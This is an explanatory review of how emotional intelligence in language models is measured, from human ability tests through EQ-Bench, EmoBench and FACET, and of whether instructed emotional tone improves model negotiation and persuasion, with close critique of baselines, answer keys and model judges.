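# Emotional intelligence in language models: how it is measured, and whether tuned affect improves persuasion and negotiation

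## What is being measured, and what counts as a better outcome

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions, both one's own and other people's. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed the concept in 1990, and psychologists have since built tests for it, modelled on intelligence tests. Researchers now give such tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have also begun to instruct or train models to write in an angry, sad or warm tone, hoping to get better deals and more persuasive messages. Whether a model that scores high on the tests is also good at negotiation and persuasion depends on what the tests measure and what counts as a better outcome.

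In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one language model sell a used mountain bike to another, with an asking price of $1,200 and a prompt that assigned the buyer an emotion. The buyer wrote, "with a heavy sigh", that it loved the bike but could afford only $600, although its private target price was $1,104. The seller replied with a sigh about the memories attached to the bike and lowered its price to $1,000 and then to $950, where they settled.

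If a buyer with no emotional instruction also paid $950 in the same sale, the sigh made no difference, but if it paid $1,050, the sigh may have saved $100. One such comparison proves little, since a model's replies vary from run to run. Long and colleagues print no neutral negotiation over this bike, so we can't credit the $250 discount to the sigh. Their prompt also told the buyer to open at around half the asking price, and an opening bid of $600 could lower the price whatever the buyer's tone.

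The three questions are whether the model can read and reason about emotion (for instance, notice that the seller minds parting with the bike), whether it expresses the emotion its instructions call for, and whether it gets a better result than it otherwise would have. An answer to one does not settle the others. A model can express sadness on instruction without any insight into the seller, and even a convincing display may not improve the result. In a negotiation over a road bike listed at $999, another of Long and colleagues' buyers told a sad story about a stolen bicycle. The seller then muddled its own offers, the buyer thanked it for a price it had just refused, and the talk ended without a deal.

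The emotional tone of a model's text goes by the name of affect. The word implies nothing about whether the model feels anything.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability

Salovey and Mayer (1990), in *Emotional intelligence*, described skills in appraising and expressing emotion accurately, regulating it, and using feelings to motivate, plan and achieve. Mayer and Salovey (1997), in *What is emotional intelligence?*, rearranged these into four branches, ordered roughly from simple skills to complex ones. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in *Emotional intelligence*, illustrated the branches with the example of a young man who visits a friend in hospital after a car accident and finds the family at the bedside.

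- Perceiving emotions: he sees worry in the relatives' faces, and notices in himself both fear and a guilty relief at having escaped the accident.
- Using emotions to help thinking: the anxiety in the room turns his attention to his friend, and the energy of his own feelings moves him to talk to the family.
- Understanding emotions: he works out that their shock is a rapid mixture of surprise, sadness and other feelings, and considers how it will change.
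- Managing emotions: he steadies himself, asks the parents how they are holding up, and listens.

Three of the branches apply fairly easily to a language model selling a bicycle. The model can detect reluctance in a message, predict that an insulting offer will turn reluctance into annoyance, and word a reply that keeps the buyer talking. The second branch is harder to apply because in a person it means that a feeling actually redirects thought, and a test can only check whether a model can match moods to the tasks they would help with.

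A rival school treats emotional intelligence as a personality trait. K. V. Petrides and Adrian Furnham defined it as "a constellation of behavioral dispositions and self-perceptions" about handling emotion, and they included empathy, impulsivity and assertiveness. Questionnaires measure the trait by asking people to describe themselves. Mayer and his co-authors object that these questionnaires mostly measure ordinary personality. Scores on Petrides and Furnham's questionnaire correlated at −0.70 with neuroticism and 0.65 with extraversion, compared with −0.08 and 0.11 for the ability test written by Mayer, Salovey and Caruso, who receive royalties from it. Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, reports that scores on performance tests and self-report questionnaires agree little or not at all.

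The trait view has some support. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014) point out in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* that an ability test measures how people perform at their best, while a questionnaire is meant to measure how they behave day to day. Negotiation is closer to day-to-day behavior, because nobody prompts negotiators to pick the most emotionally intelligent reply.

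Questionnaires are a bad way to measure emotional intelligence in a language model, though. An item such as "I understand my emotions well" draws on a person's self-concept, which mood, vanity and a lack of honest feedback can distort, as Mayer and colleagues note. But a person's self-concept is at least based on experience of dealing with emotions, whereas a model's answer follows from its training text and any persona described in the prompt. Telling a model that it is a sensitive listener will tend to produce a sensitive listener's answers without making the model any better at working out what people feel. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, therefore argue for measuring observable competence in emotionally complex situations. Even then, a model's best performance on a test may not show how it usually behaves. In their tests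 GPT-5, a 2025 model, was among the most accurate on items with fixed answers but came last of nine in judged Chinese conversations.

### Where the right answers come from

An ability test needs correct answers, and it isn't obvious how to determine them for emotions. The best-known test for humans, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each branch. Test-takers rate the emotions in photographs of faces, judge which moods would help with which kinds of thinking, work out how feelings blend and change, and rate ways of handling a situation. In one item, they choose the feeling most likely to lead to anger when it intensifies and combines with a sense of injustice. The options are frustration, guilt, melancholy and fatigue, and the correct answer is frustration.

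The MSCEIT scores answers against people's opinions, using one of two methods. Under majority scoring, an answer earns the share of respondents who chose it, so one chosen by 75% is worth 0.75. Expert scoring uses the preferences of a panel of emotion researchers. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared 21 experts with 2,112 members of the public and found that the two groups endorsed many of the same answers. When Fiori and colleagues gave the test to 729 French-speaking Belgians, scores under the two methods correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 on every branch and task, although on 12 individual items the methods did not agree at all or gave opposite results.

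That agreement could mean that experts and the public are seeing the same facts, or equally that the experts add very little to common opinion. If the correct answer is the one most people give, most people get it right, and the test cannot reward someone who is more perceptive than the majority. Fiori and colleagues found the items too easy for people of high ability. On 43 of the 50 items about perceiving emotion, the most common response was that the emotion was not present at all, so that response earned the highest score. Language models learn from an enormous record of common opinion, so tests scored this way should be particularly easy for them.

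A deeper difficulty is that the right way to handle an emotion depends on the person's goal. Fiori and colleagues give the example of an employee who suppresses anger at a supervisor's criticism. This manages the emotion well if the aim is to stay on good terms with the supervisor, but poorly if the aim is to protect one's self-esteem. Similarly, the reply that best soothes a seller may not get a bargainer the lowest price. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, who developed the MSCEIT, now argue in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) for veridical scoring, which keys each item to what is actually true about the emotion, over keys based on expert consensus.

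### Price, total gain and failed talks

Outcomes in a negotiation are easier to define. Suppose the seller of the mountain bike will not go below $800 and the buyer will not go above $1,100. These limits are their reservation prices, and the $300 between them is the range of possible agreement. Any price inside that range leaves both better off than no deal. At $950 each side gains $150, while at $880 the buyer gains $220 and the seller $80. Each side's share of the $300 is the value it claims. When price is the only issue, any gain for one side is a loss for the other, which negotiation researchers call distributive bargaining.

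Now add a lock and a roof rack that are together worth $10 to the seller and $60 to the buyer. Including them in the sale raises the total gain from $300 to $350, whatever the price. This total is the value created, and bargaining is integrative when the parties can increase it by trading across issues. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites earlier work in which agreeable and extraverted people did worse at dividing a fixed sum, but not at bargaining where they could trade across issues.

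Even a simple measure like buyer savings has more than one definition. In this example, $250 off the $1,200 asking price is 21% of that price, but 62.5% of the $400 between the asking price and the seller's floor. Long and colleagues use the first definition in their main text and the second in their appendix.

The bigger problem is leaving out negotiations that fail. Suppose a neutral buyer closes eight deals in ten attempts and gains $150 on each, while a buyer who sounds bitterly disappointed closes five and gains $200 on each. The disappointed buyer gains a third more per deal but averages $100 per attempt, compared with $120 for the neutral buyer, because a failed negotiation gains nothing. A study that reports prices only for completed deals would rank the disappointed buyer higher, even though the neutral buyer gains more overall.

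Something close to this happens in real data. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) had models bargain with one another over 350 consumer products, assigned an emotion to each side, and computed prices only from completed deals. The last column below multiplies the first two, which counts every failed negotiation as a discount of zero. The result is rough because the first two columns are averages over five models.

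| Buyer's emotion | Deal rate | Average discount when a deal closed | Average discount per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |

Fearful buyers got by far the best prices when they closed a deal, but their average discount per attempt was less than half that of neutral buyers. Angry buyers did even worse, closing only 0.4% of their talks. A higher deal rate, the share of talks that end in agreement, isn't always better, because in half of these talks the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost and walking away was the right choice. The ranking of emotions should still hold, since buyers with every emotion faced these same talks and purchases over budget were rare. In the other half, the buyer could afford 20% more than the retail price, so a lost deal was a bigger loss than the discounts alone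 suggest.

Negotiators also care about subjective value, which is their satisfaction with the terms, the process and the relationship. Vaccaro and Curhan list the counterpart's subjective value as an outcome separate from value claimed and value created. People can be satisfied with a worse deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace in which Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees, sellers got $2.68 more on average for the same item when a stronger model represented them. Yet participants rated the fairness of the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant the deal was even-handed.

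### Attitudes and actions

Persuasion needs a separate measure because it may not involve a price. A persuasion effect is how much a message or conversation changes people's stated attitudes, beyond any change in a control group. If support for a policy rises from 40 to 52 points among people who discussed the policy with a model, and from 40 to 43 among people who discussed something else with the model, the effect is 12 minus 3, or 9 points.

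Compliance means doing what somebody asked, such as donating, paying a debt or staying in a conversation. Compliance and attitude can change independently. A person may give two dollars to a charity to get away from a chatbot that expresses sadness and think no better of the charity, or may be fully persuaded of the charity's merits and still not donate. An experiment that measures only compliance or only attitude supports no conclusion about the other.

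### What a fair comparison needs

Conditioning emotion means making a model express a chosen emotion or manner. The simplest method is to ask for it in the prompt. Researchers can also put examples of the manner into the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further on selected text), or alter its internal activity while it writes. The target may be a single emotion, such as anger, or a position on the scales of warmth (friendliness and concern for the other side) and dominance (assertiveness in one's own interest), which Vaccaro and Curhan recommend. The emotion can stay fixed throughout, or it can be chosen anew at each turn by an emotion policy, a rule that is usually learned.

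Any of these needs a neutral baseline, meaning the same agent on the same task with no instruction about emotion and everything else kept equal. Otherwise, it is easy to mistake the effect of some other difference for the effect of manner. In Project Deal, items sold for about $6 more when participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, but those participants had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the effect shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. In the same market, a buyer's agent told in both runs to sound like a cowboy down on his luck bought the same broken folding bike for $65 in one and $38 in the other. Anthropic points to the model on the selling side as the difference between the runs.

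Another problem with a neutral baseline is that an emotional prompt usually contains more than an emotion. Luca and colleagues' line for anger reads "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value", which is bargaining advice, and their neutral agents got nothing in its place. They reran the experiment with the emotion's name and no advice, and the pattern held, so the advice was not what produced it. Deal rates for happy buyers ran from 20% to 39%, depending on the seller's emotion, and for angry buyers stayed below 2%. It would still be useful to give the neutral agent an equally long instruction about something unemotional, such as sentence length, to see how much any extra text changes the bargaining.

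The most informative control for an emotion policy is an agent that picks its emotions at random. Long and colleagues compared their learned policy with buyers who had no emotional prompt and buyers who kept one emotion. If a buyer with random emotions did just as well, the gain would come simply from changing emotions, and the learning would have added nothing.

Researchers also have to check that the messages express the assigned emotion, because otherwise a null result could mean that the model did not follow its instructions. Luca and colleagues had seven people read the messages, and the emotion they perceived matched the assigned one between 72% and 86% of the time.

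## Emotional intelligence tests with an answer key

An answer-keyed test has a fixed correct answer for every item, so a short program can score any model in minutes and nobody has to judge the quality of its writing. The validity of the scores therefore depends on the key. The MSCEIT's key comes from majority or expert opinion. Keys for later tests have come from theories of emotion, small panels of researchers and, in one early test of language models, the developer's own reading of a scene.

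### Models on tests written for people

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists wrote for people. Two of the tests cover understanding of emotions. In one item of the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key comes from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event. Relief, for instance, goes with the end of something unpleasant. The GEMOK-Blends test has longer stories, with details such as a quickening heartbeat or an urge to sing, and test-takers pick the pair of emotions that fits best.

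The other three tests cover management. The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) has 44 short problems, such as starting a job where nobody is friendly. Each has four possible actions, and experts set the answer key. The other two tests are subtests of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) and are about the workplace. In the regulation subtest, test-takers respond to their own emotion by choosing two of four thoughts. Two of the four are healthy, such as accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied, and two are unhealthy, such as concluding that the boss is always unfair. The management subtest is about somebody else's emotion, and its five options match five styles of handling conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. Each style is correct in four of the 20 items, so a model that always chose to accommodate would score 20%.

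The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave each model every test ten times, each time in a new conversation. The human scores came from the tests' original validation studies, which had between 112 and 200 participants, many of them students.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | People | Six models |
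|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The likeliest emotion | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The likeliest pair of emotions | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | The most effective action | 52% | 78% |
| GECo regulation | Thoughts in response to one's own emotion | 56% | 86% |
| GECo management | A response to another person's emotion | 45% | 75% |

Across the five tests, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored more than two above it, a level that only about one person in forty would exceed if scores follow a bell curve. The management subtest, the closest of the five to negotiation, was the hardest for both groups. The models also varied most on it, from 67% for Gemini to 85% for DeepSeek.

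Part of the gap may come from the instructions. On the two GECo subtests, where the gap is widest, people choose what they themselves would think or do. Someone who knows that brooding is unhealthy but does it anyway loses points for answering honestly. Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option, which tests knowledge. People's 56% on regulation is also barely above the 50% expected from picking two thoughts at random. But the models still lead by about 21 points on the other three tests, so the instructions can't explain the whole gap.

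Items that people found easy also tended to be easy for the models, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may be using the same cues in the text. The correlation could also arise if the models learned common knowledge about emotions from human writing, or if they were trained on the items themselves, since some of the item lists are online.

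GPT-4o also scored above the typical human level on the STEU in *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of the model answers still marked wrong may be reasonable. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025), a critical review, finds some of the STEU's "wrong" answers plausible, and joy seems a plausible reaction to Alfonso's news.

### New test items written by ChatGPT

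Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which they considered a stricter check of its knowledge than answering existing ones. They gave it the correct answers to the items it had missed, asked it for new scenarios, response options and an answer key, and adjusted each prompt until the output had the required format. Having the original items and answers to work from made the task easier than designing a test from nothing.

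When 434 people compared the new scenarios with the old ones, they rated only 13 of 105 as highly similar to any original, which suggests that most were not simple paraphrases. One of the 13 describes a man looking at artwork he has spent weeks perfecting, and begins "Chris felt a wave of contentment". The most similar original describes, in abstract terms, a person who reaches a goal by their own actions. The new version is more vivid, but it also gives away much of the answer.

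In five further studies, 467 people took an original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it (short forms for the STEU and STEM). Schlegel and colleagues counted the versions as equivalent only if the data ruled out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or larger than 0.15 for correlations. They used this standard because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Only difficulty met it, with people averaging 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions.

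Even this holds only for the five tests pooled together:

| Test | People's score on the original | People's score on ChatGPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 69% | 93% |
| STEU, short form | 63% | 62% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% |
| GECo regulation | 54% | 65% |
| GECo management | 54% | 49% |

The new STEM was far easier than the original and the new GEMOK-Blends much harder, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. An employer who switched from the old STEM to the new one would see scores rise even if the staff were no better at managing emotions. Low scores are also ambiguous, because ChatGPT-4 wrote the answer key as well as the questions. On several of the new GEMOK-Blends items, only a few people chose the keyed answer, which could mean that the items are subtle or that the key is wrong.

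The researchers could not establish that the original and ChatGPT-4 versions were equivalent in clarity, realism, variety of content, internal consistency, or correlations with a vocabulary test and another emotional intelligence test. The average differences were small, all below a quarter of a standard deviation. People sorted the original scenarios into 6.9 groups on average and the new ones into 6.4, and the correlation with the other emotional intelligence test was 0.32 for the originals and 0.24 for the new versions. But ChatGPT-4's version of an individual test could be much worse than the original. Internal consistency, which is high when people who do well on some items also do well on the rest, was only 0.41 out of 1 for the original short STEU and 0.11 for ChatGPT-4's version. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 is useful for drafting items but can't replace pilot studies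 with people.

### EQ-Bench: rating the strength of emotions

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) has models rate how strongly a character feels each of four emotions, which tests understanding of a mixed reaction more precisely than multiple choice does. An earlier test, SECEU, used a similar format, with the average ratings of a group of people as its key. Curie, a weak early OpenAI model, scored above the human average on SECEU. Paech attributed this partly to the key, which has the same weakness as majority scoring on the MSCEIT, so he wrote the reference ratings for EQ-Bench himself.

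The procedure for each of the 60 questions runs as follows.

1. GPT-4 writes a short dialogue. Paech specified scenes of conflict or tension, because GPT-4's other scenes lacked nuance and resolved predictably.
2. Paech picks a character and four emotions. Some are clearly wrong, some are obvious, and some require careful reading. He gives each a reference rating, and the four add up to 10.
3. The model under test rates each emotion from 0 to 10.
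4. It critiques its own answer step by step and gives revised ratings.
5. A program rescales the model's ratings so that they also add up to 10, sums their distances from the reference ratings, and subtracts the total from 10.

Suppose Dana is selling her late father's bicycle, and a buyer offers half the price and jokes that the bike belongs in a museum. How does Dana feel at the end? The ratings below are invented.

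| Emotion | Reference | Model's first rating | Rescaled to total 10 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offended | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Amused | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Relieved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first ratings total 16, so the program multiplies each by 10/16. The score is 10 − (0 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0) = 7. The model's critique might be that somebody parting with a keepsake wouldn't find the joke funny, and its revised ratings might lower "amused" to 2 and raise "reluctant" to 6. The rescaled ratings are then 5, 3.75, 1.25 and 0, the distances total 0.5, and the revised score is 9.5. A model that rated all four emotions equally would score 2.

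The program averages the scores for the first and revised answers separately, over all the questions, and keeps the higher average as the final score. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and random answers score about 0. In Paech's tests, revision raised scores by 9.3% on average but lowered them for some models.

Rescaling removes information about the overall intensity of the emotions. First ratings of 4, 2, 2 and 0 would also have scored 7, although they describe Dana as half as offended. Paech chose to rescale because people disagree about what an 8 out of 10 feels like. But in a negotiation, the difference between mild annoyance and fury may determine whether the seller walks away, and a model could score perfectly on EQ-Bench without being able to tell them apart.

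In December 2023 GPT-4 had the highest score, 62.5. SynthIA-70B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for role-play, scored 54.8, Claude 2 52.1, GPT-3.5 49.2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model 25.4. Paech did not have the resources to test people, so it's unclear whether 62.5 is better or worse than a typical person's score. He also accepts that the questions have no objectively correct answers and that the test can't measure understanding beyond that of whoever wrote the key. Strictly speaking, an EQ-Bench score measures agreement with Paech, though the ranking of models closely matched their ranking on general benchmarks.

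### EmoBench: understanding and application

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *EmoBench* to have questions that a model could not answer by association, such as linking loss with sadness. They first asked GPT-4 to generate scenarios, but its drafts named the emotions and their causes, so they used the drafts only for ideas and wrote the scenarios by hand. The test has 400 questions in English and Chinese, half on emotional understanding and half on emotional application.

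In the understanding half, a model has to name a character's emotion and its cause, and gets credit only if both are right. Many of the scenarios have a twist. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he uses it to mean "full", so his student should be proud of an F. In another, Susan is in tears after finally getting a job offer when her mother walks in and runs to hug her. Models tended to answer that the mother was delighted about the offer, although she had no way of knowing about it.

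The application half is about what to do or say. Each question involves a personal relationship, such as with a friend, or a social one, such as with a boss, and a problem that is either one's own or someone else's. Four annotators each divided one point among the options in steps of 0.25, and the option with the highest average became the correct answer. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the researchers excluded situations that some of the annotators had never experienced, which would make agreement easier.

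The right answer to one of these questions depends heavily on the relationship. Peter's best friend jokes that the group keeps losing video games because of him. Models typically chose for Peter to apologize and promise to improve, but the keyed answer is for him to joke back that he thought it was "just a game, not a battle to death". Sabour and colleagues found that models favored such general solutions without considering the relationship between the people. In bargaining, the same habit could lose money if a model answered a teasing complaint about the price with an apology and a discount.

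To reduce the effect of chance and of answer order, the researchers asked each question five times, took the most common answer, and repeated this with the options in four different orders. The English results for two of OpenAI's models were:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 59.8% | 33.1% | 2.6% |
| Application | 75.5% | 61.4% | 24.1% |

GPT-4 did slightly worse in Chinese, with 54.1% and 73.8%. The scores for understanding are low partly because a model must identify both the emotion and its cause. A model that got each right 77% of the time, independently, would score only 59%. Perspective-taking was the weakest area, at 50% for GPT-4, compared with 72% for complex emotions. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little and often made the smaller ones worse.

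On average, people outperformed all the models, though GPT-4 came close, especially on application. Sabour and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the models and the average human. However, they admitted only participants who had answered all six screening questions correctly, and those people are likely to be better than average at EmoBench questions. There were also only 12 participants for each combination of language and task, with 30 questions each. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how GPT-4 stood against the general public in 2024.

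Researchers still use EmoBench. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), for example, fine-tunes models on synthetic data that mirrors EmoBench's structure and then tests them on EmoBench. A gain after this training could come from better understanding or from practice with this style of question.

### Where newer models stand

The EQ-Bench and EmoBench scores above are out of date, since they come from models that date from 2023 or earlier. More recent tests have added images, voices and video, where a model must find the emotional cues itself instead of reading a description of them. At first, models did much worse than people on these tests. *EmoBench-M* (2025) compared 27 models on video, audio and text. People scored about 73 and the best model about 62, according to the *New Framework* review. In *Seeing is Not Understanding* (2025), which used image posts from Reddit,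 GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of nine models, but even they had trouble with sarcasm.

By late 2026 the leading models scored about as well as people on at least one video test. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions about 630 recorded social situations, covering what people feel and need, and how and when to respond. Most are multiple choice, and a model grades the 110 open questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 85.7%, Claude Opus 5 82.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 81.1%. Five people averaged 84.8%, but they answered only a random sample of 300 questions, so Gemini's lead of about one point is weak evidence that it does better than people.

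A model can sometimes score well on a video test without the video. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 64% when Hu and colleagues gave it only the questions, and 76.5% when it also had the video and speech. Evidently, general knowledge and the wording of the options were enough to answer many items. Hu and colleagues also checked whether each model's explanation fitted the recorded cues, and Gemini's score fell to 80.0% when they included this check.

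Speech looks harder, although the published scores come from older models. In *EmoS* (2026), a test of spoken emotional intelligence, people scored 84.8% and GPT-4o-Audio scored 54.1%, while guessing would score 26.4%. On the Chinese version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5%. The models relied too much on the transcript and often gave high ratings to replies that made sense but had the wrong tone of voice. Results for mixed media in *OneEmo* (2026) fall in between. Over six groups of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 72.9 and GPT-5-mini averaged 63.9. These averages combine several kinds of score, so we can't compare them directly with the accuracies on other tests.

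### What a single answer leaves out

Answer-keyed tests are good evidence that models know how people typically react and which responses psychologists recommend. By early 2025, models already scored above the average of the human samples on written vignettes. This knowledge should help a bargainer predict, for example, that a seller will resent an offer of half the asking price.

But a vignette makes the task easier by supplying the relevant facts, signaling that an emotion is at issue, and offering a short list of responses that includes the right one. Without the list, models that seemed equally capable can perform differently. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash had nearly the same overall score for recognizing what a person in a video needs, once Hu and colleagues had taken the models' explanations into account. On the 35 questions that required them to state the need in their own words,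 Claude gave a complete answer 69% of the time and Gemini 29%.

Hu and colleagues also tested timing, with questions on whether to respond, wait, listen or hold back. All 17 models scored lowest on these questions after the check on explanations. The best of the eight proprietary models chose the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 79% for people on a smaller sample. Half of all the models' correct answers on timing came with explanations that the video contradicted or only weakly supported, so some may have been lucky guesses. On 40 questions about memory of earlier exchanges, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 42.5% to 82.5% when it received the relevant history.

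Knowing what people typically feel may also be a poor guide to what a particular person feels. In *AttuneBench* (2026), models had to predict participants' own ratings of a conversation on a four-point scale. GPT-5.5 did best, matching the participant's rating 46.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Answer-keyed tests also don't measure how a model deals with the consequences of its answers. A model that picks the wrong response to Dana loses a point and moves on to the next question, but in a real sale it would have to deal with an offended Dana in its next message. Lv and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered keyed questions accurately but got poor ratings for its conversations in Chinese, which suggests that dealing with these consequences is a separate skill. Later tests such as EQ-Bench 3 use role-play over several turns to measure it.

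## Tests that judge a model's conversation

A model can word its reply to an offended seller in countless ways, so someone has to judge how good the reply is rather than check it against a fixed answer key. Human readers are slow and expensive, so most recent tests use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' replies or picks the better of two. The scores therefore reflect the judge's standards, and their usefulness depends on how well those standards match people's.

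### Role-play in EQ-Bench 3

EQ-Bench 3 is the successor to Paech's test on rating the strength of emotions. It has 45 scenarios, and in most of them Paech wrote the user's three messages in advance. The examples in its documentation include parenting problems, conflicts between partners and tension at work. Before replying, the model writes what it and the other people in the scene think and feel. After the role-play, it writes a debrief on its own performance. In a few scenarios, the model analyzes a transcript of other people's behavior instead of role-playing.

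In a test scenario, Dana might complain about a buyer who joked that her late father's bicycle belonged in a museum. The model might first write that she is hurt and that the buyer probably meant to be funny, and then write its reply to her. Having both parts makes it easier to tell whether a poor reply came from misreading Dana or from clumsy wording.

The judge can score the transcripts in two ways. With a rubric, it gives each transcript marks for qualities such as empathy and social skill, and a program converts them to a scale of 0 to 100. This costs about $1.50 per run. The other method compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario, and the judge says which is better on each criterion and by how much. It costs $10 to $20 and separates strong models much better. The EQ-Bench website lists eight criteria for these comparisons:

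- demonstrated empathy
- practical use of emotional intelligence
- depth of insight
- social dexterity
- emotional reasoning
- validating or challenging the user, as the scene requires
- tailoring the message to the audience
- overall emotional intelligence

The judge also rates each model on traits such as warmth, assertiveness, compliance and moralizing, but these ratings don't count toward the ranking.

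The default judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is from February 2025, so it is now older and weaker than many of the models it ranks. A third-party list of results on Paech's test includes only two models, Grok-4.1 Thinking with a rating of 1586 and Grok-4.1 with 1585, so it doesn't show where the leading models of late 2026 would rank. The one-point difference is also meaningless, because the margin of error on each rating is about 35 points either way in the EQ-Bench documentation's sample output.

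Another problem is that users can choose any model as the judge, including one of the models being compared. In that sample output, Mistral Medium 3 judges a contest between itself and Mistral Large, and wins by 1273 to 1127. It may well be the better model, but its own scoring is poor evidence for that.

### Knowing the answer and writing a good reply

FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test), by Lv and colleagues, contains both keyed questions and judged replies, so researchers can compare the two skills in the same models. It has 480 items in English and Chinese. Language models drafted most of them, and a team of psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote and filtered the drafts. Five of the ten tasks have an answer key. In the other five, the model writes a reply to a distressed user, usually a single message, and a judge compares it with another model's reply.

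Lv and colleagues tested nine models from 2025. The table gives the English results for two of them, with percentages for tasks with an answer key and ratings for judged tasks. The average rating across models is somewhat above 1000.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-5 | Kimi-k2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent emotion | Name an emotion that the speaker expresses openly | 60.3% | 47.5% |
| Hidden emotion | Name the emotion behind a guarded or sarcastic remark | 31.9% | 23.3% |
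| Emotion prediction | Predict a reaction from the situation | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Social adequacy | Choose the best response to a social dilemma | 57.2% | 69.4% |
| Crisis recognition | Grade a person's suicide risk on five levels | 64.4% | 51.7% |
| Emotion matching | Reply in a tone that suits the user's mood | 653 | 1004 |
| Empathetic understanding | Show a grasp of this user's particular situation | 801 | 1261 |
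| Emotion deepening | Help the user explore a feeling | 1116 | 1227 |
| Emotion regulation | Suggest a workable way to cope | 1474 | 1602 |
| Expression naturalness | Sound like a person in everyday conversation | 604 | 1339 |

GPT-5 ranked second on the keyed tasks, with an average of 53.78%, but eighth of nine for its replies. Moonshot AI's Kimi-k2 ranked sixth on the keyed tasks, with 46.89%, but first for its replies. Across all nine models, the correlation between the keyed average and the reply rating works out at −0.08 in English and −0.25 in Chinese. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but a strong positive one would probably have shown up.

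One of the Chinese cases shows why GPT-5 lost points. A woman prepares a candlelit dinner for her anniversary, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had just reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of possible solutions. Doubao-Seed-1.6, the top-rated model in Chinese, pointed out the hurtful contrast between her husband remembering a colleague's occasion and forgetting hers.

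Whether Doubao's reply is better depends on what the woman wants. Psychologists wrote the judge's instructions, which tell it to penalize stock phrases and, when scoring naturalness, structured phrasing such as "first, second". They also set a length penalty. In English, a winning reply of 300 to 480 words loses one level of its winning margin, and a longer one has to be far better to win at all. This corrects for model judges' tendency to favor long answers, but it also disadvantages models that write detailed advice. The ratings measure how well a reply fits these psychologists' idea of good support, so a user who wants practical advice might rank the models differently.

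### Hidden emotions

All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones. In one item, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He says he was just clearing his phone's memory. She remarks that he and his ex are chatting so happily that perhaps she should keep out of the way. The answer marked correct is dissatisfaction or anger. The best model on this task in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38.3%.

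Models choose from 62 emotions, and only an exact match counts, even though the list includes emotions as similar as anger, irritability, annoyance, resentment, grievance, aversion and dissatisfaction. When a junior employee answered vague criticism by asking whether his senior colleague had any specific suggestions, most models chose grievance, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. That is more a near miss than a failure to notice the emotion. But the same list and rule apply to openly expressed emotions, where GPT-5 scored almost twice as high, so strict scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

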